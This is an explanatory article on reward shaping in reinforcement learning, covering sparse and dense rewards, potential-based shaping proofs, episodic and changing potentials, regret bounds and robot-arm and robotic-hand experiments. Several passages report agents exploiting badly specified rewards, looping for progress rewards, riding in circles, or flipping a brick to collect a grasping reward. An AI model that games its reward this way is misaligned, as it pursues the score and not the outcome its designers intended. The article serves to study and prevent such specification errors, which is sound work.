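# Reward Shaping with Dense Auxiliary Rewards: Benefits, Specification Errors and the Cost of Automation

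## Sparse goals, dense rewards and what shaping adds

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The score for finishing a task often comes too rarely to learn from, so the designer adds smaller rewards for signs of progress. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describe it as a method with roots in animal training, where extra rewards make a hard problem easier. Elsewhere in the survey, they use the term more narrowly for an addition that speeds up learning without changing the best behaviour. The broad meaning is safer to start from, because some additions that designers call shaping do change the best behaviour.

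### A robot and a doorway

A wheeled robot must leave a room through its only doorway. The *agent* is the program that drives the robot. At each time step, say ten times a second, the agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation (position, heading, distance to nearby obstacles), and picks an *action*, such as a wheel speed and a turn. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, possibly with some randomness, and learning means changing the policy. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position until the robot gets through the doorway or time runs out.

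The learning algorithm maximises the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less, by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is discounted to 0.37 of its value. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the usual rule of thumb that the agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps, here 100, which is ten seconds of driving for this robot. If the doorway is a minute away at the start, the reward for reaching it is discounted to about 0.002 of its value.

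A *sparse reward* for the task would be 1 when the robot crosses the threshold and 0 at every other step. A *dense reward* varies at most or all steps. For example, it might be positive for each centimetre the robot moves closer to the doorway and negative for each centimetre it moves away. To guide the agent, the reward has to vary, not merely be nonzero. In a grid world described by Ibrahim and colleagues, the reward is +10 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, so until the agent first reaches the goal, every step gives the same reward and nothing indicates which way to go. If the designer adds the distance-based reward to the reward for crossing the threshold, the added reward is a *shaping reward*.

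The *true objective*, the measure of success that the designer cares about, differs from all of these. For the robot, it might be the share of episodes in which the robot gets out of the room without hitting anyone. Even the sparse reward leaves out collisions, but it tends to be closer to the true objective than a dense reward is, because it contains fewer guesses about how to do the task.

### Why a sparse reward is slow

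In a simplified version, the room is a chain of positions. At each position the agent has two actions, one that moves it one position closer to the doorway and one that sends it back to the start. Which action does which varies by position. The doorway is 20 moves from the start, an episode lasts 20 steps, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the doorway.

An untrained agent chooses at random, and to reach the goal it must choose correctly 20 times in a row. The chance of that is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Until it succeeds, every episode has a return of zero, so the agent learns nothing from its failures. At ten steps a second, an episode takes two seconds and the average wait for a first success is about 24 days of continuous driving. Each extra position halves the chance of success, and with 30 positions the average wait is about a century.

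If the agent now receives 0.01 for each advance, half of all first moves earn a reward immediately. Suppose the agent follows a crude rule: repeat an action that earned a reward, drop one that did not, and guess where it has no experience. Every failed episode then contains at least one wrong move that the agent will not make again, and there are only 20 wrong moves to make. The agent therefore reaches the goal by its 21st episode, within 42 seconds. Practical algorithms adjust their policies gradually and need many more episodes. But under this rule an extra position adds at most one failed episode, whereas without the added rewards it doubled the average wait. Even a single reward at the halfway point would cut the average wait from about a million episodes to about 2,000, provided the agent retains the first half of the route once it has found it.

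Chains of this kind are standard tests. In *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017), the wrong action ends the episode, and the number of exploratory episodes grows exponentially with the length of the chain. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a "combination lock" with ten actions at each step, where choosing at random finds the best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Scrambling the correct actions also matters. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) points out that on an ordered chain, where "right" is always correct, a neural network easily generalises to "always go right" and then suddenly solves the whole chain.

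The million-to-one figure depends on the chain sending the agent back to the start after any wrong action. If a wrong action instead moved it back one position, and the episode had no time limit, random driving would reach the doorway after 420 steps on average, even without shaping. Sparse rewards therefore make learning slow mainly when few routes lead to the goal and a mistake loses much of the agent's progress. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* calls the chain very representative of sparse-reward problems and compares it with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game known for being hard to explore. That seems fair for tasks where one mistake ends the attempt, but less fair for a robot in an open room.

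The exponential figure also applies to undirected exploration, meaning random action with no memory of what the agent has already tried. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that an agent built on deliberately varied initial guesses solved a chain of length 17 within 5,000 episodes, where random action would need about 131,000. Better exploration is therefore an alternative to shaping, and the gain from shaping looks smaller when compared with a good explorer than with a random one. The gain looks large compared with many simple algorithms in common use, which mostly follow their current best guess and occasionally act at random. Before the first reward, these algorithms have no useful guess to follow, and the paper notes that more randomness is better at this stage.

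### Exploration and credit assignment

*Exploration* is the search for behaviour worth repeating, and it is almost the only difficulty in the chain. Once the agent has reached the goal, it has little left to work out, because all 20 actions in the successful episode were necessary. *Credit assignment*, a term that goes back to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1961, is the separate problem of deciding which of many actions produced a result. A robot that gets through the doorway after 300 steps, including several detours and a collision with a chair, receives one reward and has to work out which of those steps helped earn it.

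Credit assignment can be hard even when success is common. Suppose each of the 300 actions independently adds a small random amount to a final score, and the agent sees only the total. The variance of the total is 300 times that of a single contribution, so the agent needs roughly 300 times as many episodes to tell whether one action helps as it would if each contribution arrived with the action that produced it.

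A dense reward can ease both difficulties. It gives failures different scores, so an episode ending one metre from the doorway scores higher than one ending five metres away, and the agent can improve before it has ever succeeded. It also shortens the delay between an action and its reward, which makes credit assignment easier.

The benefits of shaping depend on the small rewards leading the agent toward the goal. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022) uses two versions of the combination lock. The dense version pays the agent for staying in the good states. The sparse version has a reward of 1 at the end and an "anti-shaped" reward of 0.1, available half the time, that draws the agent off the good path. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses a lock with two branches, whose final rewards are 0.25 and 1. Any wrong action on either branch sends the agent to a dead end for the rest of the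 episode. An agent that has mastered the poorer branch therefore earns less if it changes any single action, although a very different sequence of actions would earn four times as much. Such behaviour is called a *local optimum*, and a badly placed shaping reward can create one in a task that had none.

### From pigeons to robots

The term "shaping" comes from psychology. An article on animal training, *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, traces its first use to "How to Teach Animals", by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. In shaping, the trainer rewards rough approximations to the desired behaviour, then only closer ones. Skinner's 1958 recollection of teaching a pigeon to bowl illustrates the sparse-reward problem. He and his colleagues wanted the bird to swipe a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. So they began to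 reward anything that faintly resembled one, at first just looking at the ball, and then raised the standard. Within minutes the pigeon was bouncing the ball off the walls of the box.

Researchers in robot learning took up the idea in the 1990s, when a physical robot could run only a few trials. Maja Mataric published *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994) and briefly described her experiments in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996). Four wheeled robots had to collect pucks and bring them home. Each robot chose among five ready-made behaviours (avoiding, dispersing, searching, homing and resting) according to four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it was holding a puck. There were only sixteen combinations of conditions and five behaviours, but sensor noise and the other robots made quick, even exploration impossible.

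Mataric therefore rewarded several goals separately and added "progress estimators", functions that rewarded or penalised a robot according to its measurable progress towards a particular goal. The estimators were meant to help with both difficulties above, by encouraging exploration and by making it less likely that a robot would receive credit for bad behaviour that had reached the goal by luck. She compared the full scheme with the same scheme without the progress estimators, and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, rewarded only when a puck dropped in the home region. She measured the percentage of the correct policy that the robots learned, averaged over 20 trials. Mataric concluded that noisy, complex settings require the designer to build knowledge of the domain into the reward. She also believed that the method would speed up learning in any domain, but her two tasks, puck collecting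 and box pushing with two six-legged robots, could not establish that.

Animal trainers withdraw the early rewards as the animal learns. Once a pigeon reliably looks at a ball, looking earns nothing, and the bird has to do more. Robot training often omits this step, and the shaping term stays in the reward function from the first episode to the last. The learning algorithm then favours whatever policy earns the most task reward and shaping reward combined.

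Even small rewards for progress can go wrong in the chain. Suppose an episode runs for up to 1,000 steps and ends on arrival, with a reward of 0.01 for each advance and 1 for arriving. Without discounting, going straight to the doorway earns 1.20. Advancing 19 positions, taking the wrong action and starting again, 50 times over, earns 9.50 and never gets the robot out of the room. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight earns slightly more than looping, 1.01 against 0.95. If the reward for an advance rises to 0.02, looping again earns more, 1.91 against 1.19. This is a *specification error*, a mismatch between the behaviour that a reward function favours and the behaviour that its designer wanted. One remedy is to reward only changes in a *potential function*, which gives each state a fixed score, so that falling back takes away what advancing earned.

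Designers can also help an agent learn from a sparse reward without changing the reward function. A curriculum gives the agent easier tasks first, such as driving through a wide doorway before a narrow one. Demonstrations give it examples of success to imitate, such as recordings of a person steering the robot out of the room. Designers can also choose starting states that put the robot close to the doorway in some episodes, so that even random driving succeeds often enough for the agent to learn from it.

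Shaping changes the reward function, so a designer has reason to weigh its benefits against the errors it can cause. The chain example suggests an exponential saving, but it compares shaping with random search in an environment designed to make random search fail. Roy describes a navigation agent that is rewarded for getting closer to its destination and learns to run in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without arriving. He observes that designers want a reward function to produce both fast learning and behaviour that matches their intentions, and that these two aims often conflict.

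People mostly find reward functions by trial and error, and as Roy points out, each trial means training an agent to convergence, which takes a lot of time and resources. An automatic search also requires *training runs*, each one the complete training of an agent under one fixed reward function. Someone must still supply the true objective that the search uses to compare the results.

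## What the proofs show about added rewards

If the designer rewards only changes in a potential function, the robot gains nothing by going back to the start and advancing again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. In their method, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. On each move from s to a next state s′, the agent receives the task reward plus

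F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the agent already uses.

An *optimal policy* is one that earns the highest expected return from every state. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks, a property called *policy invariance*. Even if the designer mistakenly gives the far corner of the room a higher potential than the doorway, this cannot make staying in the corner optimal.

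### Why the potentials cancel

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same goes for γ²Φ(s₂) and everything after it. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps, only the two ends remain:

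γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so the added rewards change every policy's return by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reaches the same result through the Bellman equation. This equation sets the value of an action, Q(s, a), equal to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

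Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. The right-hand side now contains the shaped reward, R + F, so Q − Φ is the correct set of action values for the shaped task. All the actions in a state lose the same Φ(s), and the best one is still the best. Klassen adds that the value of every policy, optimal or not, falls by Φ(s). A policy that earns 2 less than the best possible return with shaping also earns 2 less without it, which means that near-optimal policies carry over too.

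### A loop of two states

Let A be a position in the room and B a position one step nearer the doorway. The designer pays 1 for each approach, from A to B, and charges nothing for a retreat. An agent that goes back and forth forever earns

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.99, an agent that goes back and forth in the room collects a discounted total of about 50 in added rewards. If leaving the room earns 10, the agent does better to stay, even when the doorway is one step away. Ng and colleagues traced several known failures of shaping to rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly like this. The best-known case is a simulated bicycle that rode in circles.

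If A has a potential of 0 and B has a potential of 1, the move from A to B earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. The move back earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later. The round trip is worth exactly zero, however often the agent repeats it.

Individual moves around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, although people sometimes conclude that a loop can never earn any. The theorem requires only that all policies end up with the same total. An agent that starts at B and goes back and forth forever loses about 0.02 per round trip, which adds up to −1. One that stands still at B loses 0.01 at every step, which also adds up to −1. Any other behaviour that starts at B and never ends has the same total, −Φ(B).

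According to Parr's lecture *Shaping* (2024), practitioners sometimes leave the discount factor out of F and reward the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the two-state loop, a round trip then earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which adds up to about 0.50 over an endless run. That is harmless next to a goal reward of 10, but the total grows with the potentials. If B has a potential of 100 instead of 1, the loop is worth 50 again.

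### What "necessary" means here

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any added reward that does not have the potential form, there is some choice of dynamics (the rules by which actions lead to new states) and task reward for which the addition makes a wrong policy optimal. The addition may still be harmless in the task at hand, but guaranteeing this requires further assumptions about the task.

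The potential form follows from a short argument. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other, and the task reward is zero everywhere, so all policies are equally good. To keep them equally good, the added rewards must give every route out of a state s the same discounted total, W(s). The added reward for one move plus the discounted total from the next state must then equal the total from the current state, so F + γW(s′) = W(s). This gives F = W(s) − γW(s′), which is the potential form with Φ = −W. If F does not have this form, two routes from some state collect different totals. The agent then prefers the route with the higher total, even if the other route earns a task reward, provided that reward is smaller than the difference.

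In the chain of 20 moves to the doorway, the reward for each advance does not have the potential form. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.01 per advance was harmless, but 0.02 made looping worth more than reaching the doorway. The designer of a non-potential reward therefore has to check it against the task, the discount factor and the size of the other rewards, while a potential-based reward needs no such check.

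Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward changes preserve the optimal policies when the environment is fixed. A new reward function preserves them if some function Ψ can serve as its value function, meaning that in each state s, the expected sum of the new reward and the discounted Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Potential shaping meets this condition, and so do many other changes. The wider class is of little practical use to a designer because checking the condition requires knowing which actions are optimal, which is what training is supposed to find out.

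The original proof that potential shaping is the only added reward that always preserves optimal policies assumes that the dynamics are unrestricted, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that the result still holds when the designer knows certain facts about the dynamics.

### Episodes that end

The cancellation above left a term γᴺΦ(s_N), which vanishes only if the run goes on forever. Most training uses episodes that end, and the state in which an episode ends depends on the agent's actions.

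*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, a worthless one that earns a task reward of 0 on entry and a good one that earns 100. The designer has assigned a potential of 1,000 to the worthless state, 10 to the good one and 0 to the state before them. With shaping, the agent earns 1,000γ for entering the worthless state and 100 + 10γ for entering the good one, so it prefers the worthless state for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

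Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the last move. That fails because the same misleading difference can arise one step earlier, in the states just before the end. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops does work. The shaping reward for the last move is then γ × 0 − Φ(s), which removes the potential the agent has accumulated.

The rule also covers time limits, which are easy to forget. Say the robot's potential is 5 minus its distance from the doorway in metres, and time runs out when it is one metre away. The last step must take back the potential of 4. Otherwise the robot gains reward by ending an episode near the doorway without going through it. The same position keeps its usual potential when the robot reaches it partway through an episode.

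### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to revise the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is allowed, provided the rewards use the right versions of the potential. In Bahrpeyma's notation, the reward for the move at step k is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

so that the potential credited on arrival in a state is the same one that the agent gives up on leaving it. Suppose instead that the robot receives 0.99 for arriving at B while B's potential is 1, and that the designer lowers B's potential to 0 before the robot leaves. Leaving now costs nothing, and the robot has gained 0.99 by visiting B. If the potential is a novelty score that falls with each visit, this sort of mismatch happens constantly.

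Replay buffers, which store past moves so that the agent can learn from them again, create the same risk. Bahrpeyma distinguishes between updating a stored reward by recomputing only the arrival potential, which breaks the cancellation, and recomputing both potentials under the current version, which gives a valid shaping reward until the next revision. Even with the second method, each revision slightly changes the learning problem, and the theorem does not cover how well a neural network learns under those changes.

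Bootstrapped shaping takes the potential from the agent's own estimates. Suppose the potential is a fixed fraction η of the agent's current estimate of each state's value. If the estimates converge to V′, then V′ = V* − ηV′, where V* is the best achievable return under the task reward, so V′ = V*/(1 + η). With η = 0.5, the estimates converge to two-thirds of the true values, and the best action in each state is unchanged.

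This calculation assumes that the estimates converge. Bahrpeyma lists a 2025 method by Adamczyk and colleagues among those that refine the shaping term with learned values, and notes that its convergence analysis is for the tabular case. He also cautions that the 2012 theorem does not fully cover such cases. When the potential depends on the learner's contents, the theorem applies to a much larger problem whose state includes those contents, and invariance in the original task does not automatically follow.

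The potential form is also awkward for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Forbes and colleagues have developed corrections for these bonuses. As Bahrpeyma describes them, a 2024 method gives the agent its bonuses but subtracts them all by the end of the episode, while a 2025 method uses the agent's value estimates to adjust any bonus that would make a worse action look better. On Montezuma's Revenge, the 2025 method kept the benefit of the bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. The 2025 method's guarantee assumes that training ends in a stable policy.

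### What the learner does with the added reward

The results so far concern which policy is best. How added rewards affect learning depends on the algorithm, and for one standard algorithm the effect is surprisingly simple.

Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each action in each state, its estimate of the return. After each move, it adjusts the entry part of the way toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives the shaping reward. The other does not, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Given the same experience, the error that drives the first learner's update is

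r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's error is identical, because its larger entries for the next state contribute Φ(s′) and its larger entry for the current state contributes −Φ(s). The two tables therefore stay exactly Φ(s) apart throughout training. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between entries for the same state, so with those rules the two learners also behave identically.

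For a learner that stores its values in a table, a fixed potential has the same effect as an initial guess at those values. In the doorway chain, the guess would be that positions near the doorway are worth more. When the robot tries an action that sends it back to the start, the start's low value reduces the table entry for that action, so the robot prefers the other action next time. Wiewiora advised setting the table's initial values instead of changing the reward.

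His result also shows that a badly chosen potential, though harmless in theory, can leave the million-to-one search in place. In tasks where the agent must reach a goal, initial values below the true ones can make the search exponentially long, while in deterministic environments, values above the true ones make its length polynomial in the number of states and actions.

The equivalence fails for potentials that change over time. In a continuous state space there is no table to fill in, and Wiewiora left open how much shaping would add there. Potentials can depend on the action as well as the state, an extension that *Calculus on MDPs* credits to Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan. The values of different actions then shift by different amounts, and the agent has to correct for this when it chooses among them.

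#### Adding a constant to every potential

Adding a constant c to every potential changes each step's shaping reward by the same amount, −(1 − γ)c, and cannot affect which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the constant can still determine whether learning succeeds. An early reward raises or lowers an action's table entry depending on how the reward compares with the entry's initial value. The agent drops good and bad actions alike after one try if every shaped reward is too low, and repeats whatever it tried first if every one is too high.

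An experiment on a 25-by-25 grid illustrates this, using the best possible potential, V*. Each optimal action then earns exactly zero, and every other action earns less. Even so, agents whose tables started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps, whereas those that started at 0 improved quickly.

One remedy is to shift the potentials of all non-final states so that each step's reward changes by b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the initial table value and r is the ordinary reward per step. In a grid task with a reward only at the goal, the agents reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the initial values.

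When the task reward was −1 per step, some runs learned very quickly, but others got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out, even though the optimal policy was the same in all of them. With γ = 0.95 and a table of zeros, the formula gives b = 1, which means lowering every non-final potential by 20. Final states must keep a potential of zero, so the last step of any episode earns a bonus of nearly 20, even when the episode times out far from the goal.

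A related flaw affects any potential that varies smoothly. Suppose the robot's potential is 10 and a small step toward the doorway raises it to 10.05. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05, so the robot loses reward for making progress. The shaping rewards still add up correctly over the whole run, but an agent that judges actions by their immediate effect will be misled for a while.

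#### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when high returns follow them. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the expected adjustment unchanged and can increase its variance. Because the shaping rewards again form a telescoping sum, they lower every return from state s onward by Φ(s). Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so subtracting it does not change the expected adjustment.

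Shaping can greatly change the variance of the estimated policy adjustment. Suppose an agent picks between two actions with equal probability, one leading to a return of 1 and the other to a return of 0. For a standard two-action policy, the estimated adjustment is 0.5 times the return after the first action and −0.5 times the return after the second, so it is either 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.25. If the state has a potential of 0.5, the returns become 0.5 and −0.5, and the estimate is always 0.25, with zero variance. If the potential is −10, the returns become 11 and 10, and the estimate is either 5.5 or −5. The average is still 0.25, but the variance is 441 times as large as without shaping.

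In the doorway chain, then, a policy gradient method that uses complete returns gains nothing on average from a potential, however good, and still has to wait for the rare success. The plain reward of 0.01 per advance changes the expected adjustment and helps, but it lacks the guarantee. Many practical methods instead cut the return off after n steps and add a learned estimate of the rest. The potentials then leave a term γⁿΦ at the cut-off, which serves as a first guess at the value the agent has not yet learned.

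### How much faster learning can be

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) give one of the few proofs that bound how much time a good potential saves, which the results above leave open. They consider a task with a finite number of states S and actions A, where each episode lasts H steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent knows the reward function but not the dynamics. They measure *regret*, which is how much less return the agent collects over T training episodes than it would by following an optimal policy from the start.

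The designer supplies Ṽ, a rough estimate of the best achievable return from each state. The estimate may be wrong, but there must be some factor β ≥ 1 such that the true value V*(s) is at most βṼ(s) in every state s.

The agent uses UCBVI, an exploration algorithm that learns a model of the dynamics and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The bonus makes the agent's value estimates optimistic so that it keeps trying an action until the evidence rules it out. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues scaled the bonus by Ṽ, so that the agent spends less effort on states that look poor, and capped the estimated value of each state at βṼ. Neither change adds a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, so the result is about a different use of the same kind of knowledge.

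The cap lets the agent skip parts of the environment. If an action's reward plus the capped value of the next state is lower than V*(s) by at least Δ, the agent tries that action only about β²Ṽ²max/Δ² times, ignoring constants and logarithms, where Ṽmax is the largest estimate. With β = 1.5, Ṽmax = 1 and Δ = 0.1, that is about 225 tries. Once the agent rules out the action, it also stops visiting any state it could reach only through such actions. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on the right, ruling out one such action at the junction can keep it out of the whole left half.

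The bound on regret has two parts. Up to constants and logarithms, the main part is

H · β · Ṽmax · √(S_left · A · T)

where S_left is the number of states that the agent cannot rule out in this way. The rest grows only with the logarithm of T, though it can be large when Δ is small. For ordinary UCBVI, the corresponding main part is H² · √(S · A · T).

The two reductions depend on different knowledge. If an episode lasts 100 steps and can earn at most 1 in total, replacing one factor of H by βṼmax can turn a factor of 100 into a factor of about 1. A constant estimate of 1 in every state would achieve the same reduction, though it contains no information about where the goal is. Ruling out states requires knowing something about the route. If half the states are ruled out, the main term falls by 29%, because it scales with the square root of the number of states.

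These savings are relative to a learner that already explores well, not one that acts randomly. An older analysis by Laud and DeJong, which Bahrpeyma summarises, also suggests that added rewards can shorten learning. If informative rewards follow soon after the actions that cause them, learning time depends on the size of a critical region rather than the size of the whole state space.

#### When the estimate is bad

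As β grows, the cap gets looser and rules out less. Where moves earn no immediate reward and the cap is too high by the full factor β, it rules out an action only if the action leads to states worth less than 1/β of the current one. That threshold is two-thirds of the current state's value when β = 1.5 but only a tenth when β = 10, and few wrong moves lose that much value. Once β is large enough, the cap rules out no states, and the agent has to explore everything, as it would have without the estimate.

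An estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. If βṼ falls below the true value somewhere on the best route, the cap can make that route look worse than it is, and the agent may abandon it. The proof does not cover this case. Potential-based shaping does not have this problem, because it preserves the optimal policy under any potential. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several values of β and using a selection procedure that favours those with higher returns.

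The tests ran the algorithm in small mazes, using estimates made by multiplying the true values by random factors. Shaping helped a lot in a double corridor, where half the maze was irrelevant, and much less in a single corridor, where there was nothing to skip. Performance was about the same with β at 1.2 or 1.5, and got worse with very large values of β. Bad estimates did less harm in the open grid than in the corridors, because the grid offers many routes to the goal. The tests support the account of where the savings come from. They give little evidence of how good a designer's estimate would be in practice, since the true values were available from the start.

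### What the proofs leave open

Policy invariance means that the added reward does not change which policy is optimal, but training may end long before the agent finds that policy. In the combination lock with two branches, a potential that rises more steeply along the poorer branch will tend to draw the agent into that local optimum first. The better branch is still optimal, but the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will reach it before the training budget runs out.

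The guarantee also covers only the task reward. If the reward for crossing the threshold ignores collisions, adding a potential does not correct that omission. A designer who wants the robot to drive smoothly or keep its distance from people wants to change which policy is optimal, and a potential cannot do that.

Accounts differ on how far practice has followed the theory. Parr told students that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping", but Gupta, Zhai and colleagues write that designers rarely use unbiased potential-based shaping and mostly build heuristic rewards by hand. The latter account fits better with the limits above, because potentials cannot express new preferences and, for some algorithms, do little to speed up learning.

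The proofs also do not show how to choose the potential. Klassen notes that setting Φ = V* would make learning easy, since every state in the shaped task would then have an optimal value of zero, but anyone who knows V* has already solved the task. Ng and colleagues approximated V* instead. In a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time, their potential was the negative of the estimated number of moves to the goal, calculated by dividing the distance in grid steps by 0.8. In a version where the agent had to collect flags in order, they estimated the remaining time from the number of flags already collected.

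Both estimates work because the designer could see the route. Straight-line distance is a poor guide when a wall is in the way. Researchers have begun to get potentials from other sources, including vision-language models, which process images and text together. Bootstrapped shaping needs no designer, but when the reward is sparse, the agent's estimates contain no information about the goal until it has reached the goal once.

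## Training experiments: faster learning and unexpected errors

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) are unusually open about how they wrote a dense reward by trial and error. Their simulated robot arm had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Shaping led to a large gain, but the same experiment also produced several errors.

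### Stacking one brick on another

The arm has six joints and a gripper with three fingers, and the agent sets all nine velocities at every step. An episode lasts 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. With a sparse reward of 1 for success, random exploration was enough for agents to learn to lift a brick from the table, and for agents that started with the brick in the gripper to learn to stack it. The first good policies appeared after 200,000 to 300,000 steps. To learn the whole task this way, an agent would have to grasp the brick and then stack it by luck in one episode.

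The designers therefore divided the task into stages and gave each stage a reward:

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Gripper is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasping | First brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stacking | Bricks are stacked | 1 |
| Approaching (smooth) | Rises as the gripper nears the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Carrying (smooth) | Rises as the held brick nears its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |

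The agent receives the reward for its current stage at every step, so a robot that stacks the bricks early receives 1 per step for the rest of the episode.

Popov and colleagues trained ten agents under each of four versions of the reward. Agents rewarded only for stacking failed to learn. When the reward also included 0.25 for grasping, agents learned to grasp, but very slowly. With a further 0.125 for reaching, they learned to grasp much faster but still did not stack the bricks. Only agents trained with all the stages and the smooth distance terms solved the task. They needed fewer than 10 million steps, or less than ten hours with 16 simulated robots collecting experience in parallel.

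Judging by the table, the fixed amounts were probably not enough because a robot holding the brick earns 0.25 whether the brick is just above its target or far from it. The smooth term for carrying gives a higher reward as the brick gets closer to the target. But the full version adds both smooth terms at once, so the experiment does not measure how much each contributed.

Earlier drafts of the reward had failed in three ways. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the robot to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, the robot held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. A Duplo brick is about 2 cm tall, so a brick being lowered onto another probably drops below the 3 cm line just before it is in place. In the third, the robot flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the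 designers had measured the brick's height from the wrong point and flipping it was enough to collect the grasping reward.

The study also tested changing where episodes begin as an alternative to shaping. In a simple version, some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper. Agents with only the sparse stacking reward still learned nothing, but agents with shaped rewards all improved, and some whose only extra reward was for grasping now solved the whole task. In a finer version, a trained controller ran for a random number of steps before the learning agent took over, so that episodes began anywhere along a successful attempt. All the agents, including those with only the sparse reward, then learned a robust policy within a million steps, which took under an hour on 16 simulated robots.

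That is about a tenth of the experience allowed for full shaping, but the million steps don't include whatever was needed to produce the controller. If the controller came from a shaped reward, the designer has only moved the shaping to an earlier stage. Popov and colleagues point out that a human demonstrator could replace the controller. The task would then need no reward terms for reaching or grasping.

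### How much time shaping saves

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints on four tasks and measured the hours of robot time it needed to succeed in 90% of attempts. They compared a policy gradient method with a sparse reward, the same method with a shaped reward, and a version with a sparse reward that also learned from 25 demonstrations.

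| Task | Sparse reward | Shaped reward | Sparse reward and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball to a target | never | 98 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Hammering in a nail | never | 50 hours | 6.1 hours |
| Opening a latched door | never | 16.2 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Turning a pen in the hand | 322 hours | 96 hours | 3.3 hours |

Random movements sometimes succeeded at turning the pen, and shaping cut the training time for that task to less than a third. On the other three tasks, random movements never succeeded, and the first algorithm learned only with shaping. A second algorithm, DDPG, failed even with the shaped rewards and considerable tuning.

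Rajeswaran and colleagues describe designing the shaped rewards as careful, laborious work, and the resulting policies had faults that the 90% figure does not reflect. The hand held the hammer awkwardly and used its wrist oddly to unlatch the door. A policy trained to move one ball performed badly when the ball's mass or size changed, while policies trained with demonstrations did much better. The researchers' explanation is that people have a robust idea of how to do these tasks but struggle to put it into a formula.

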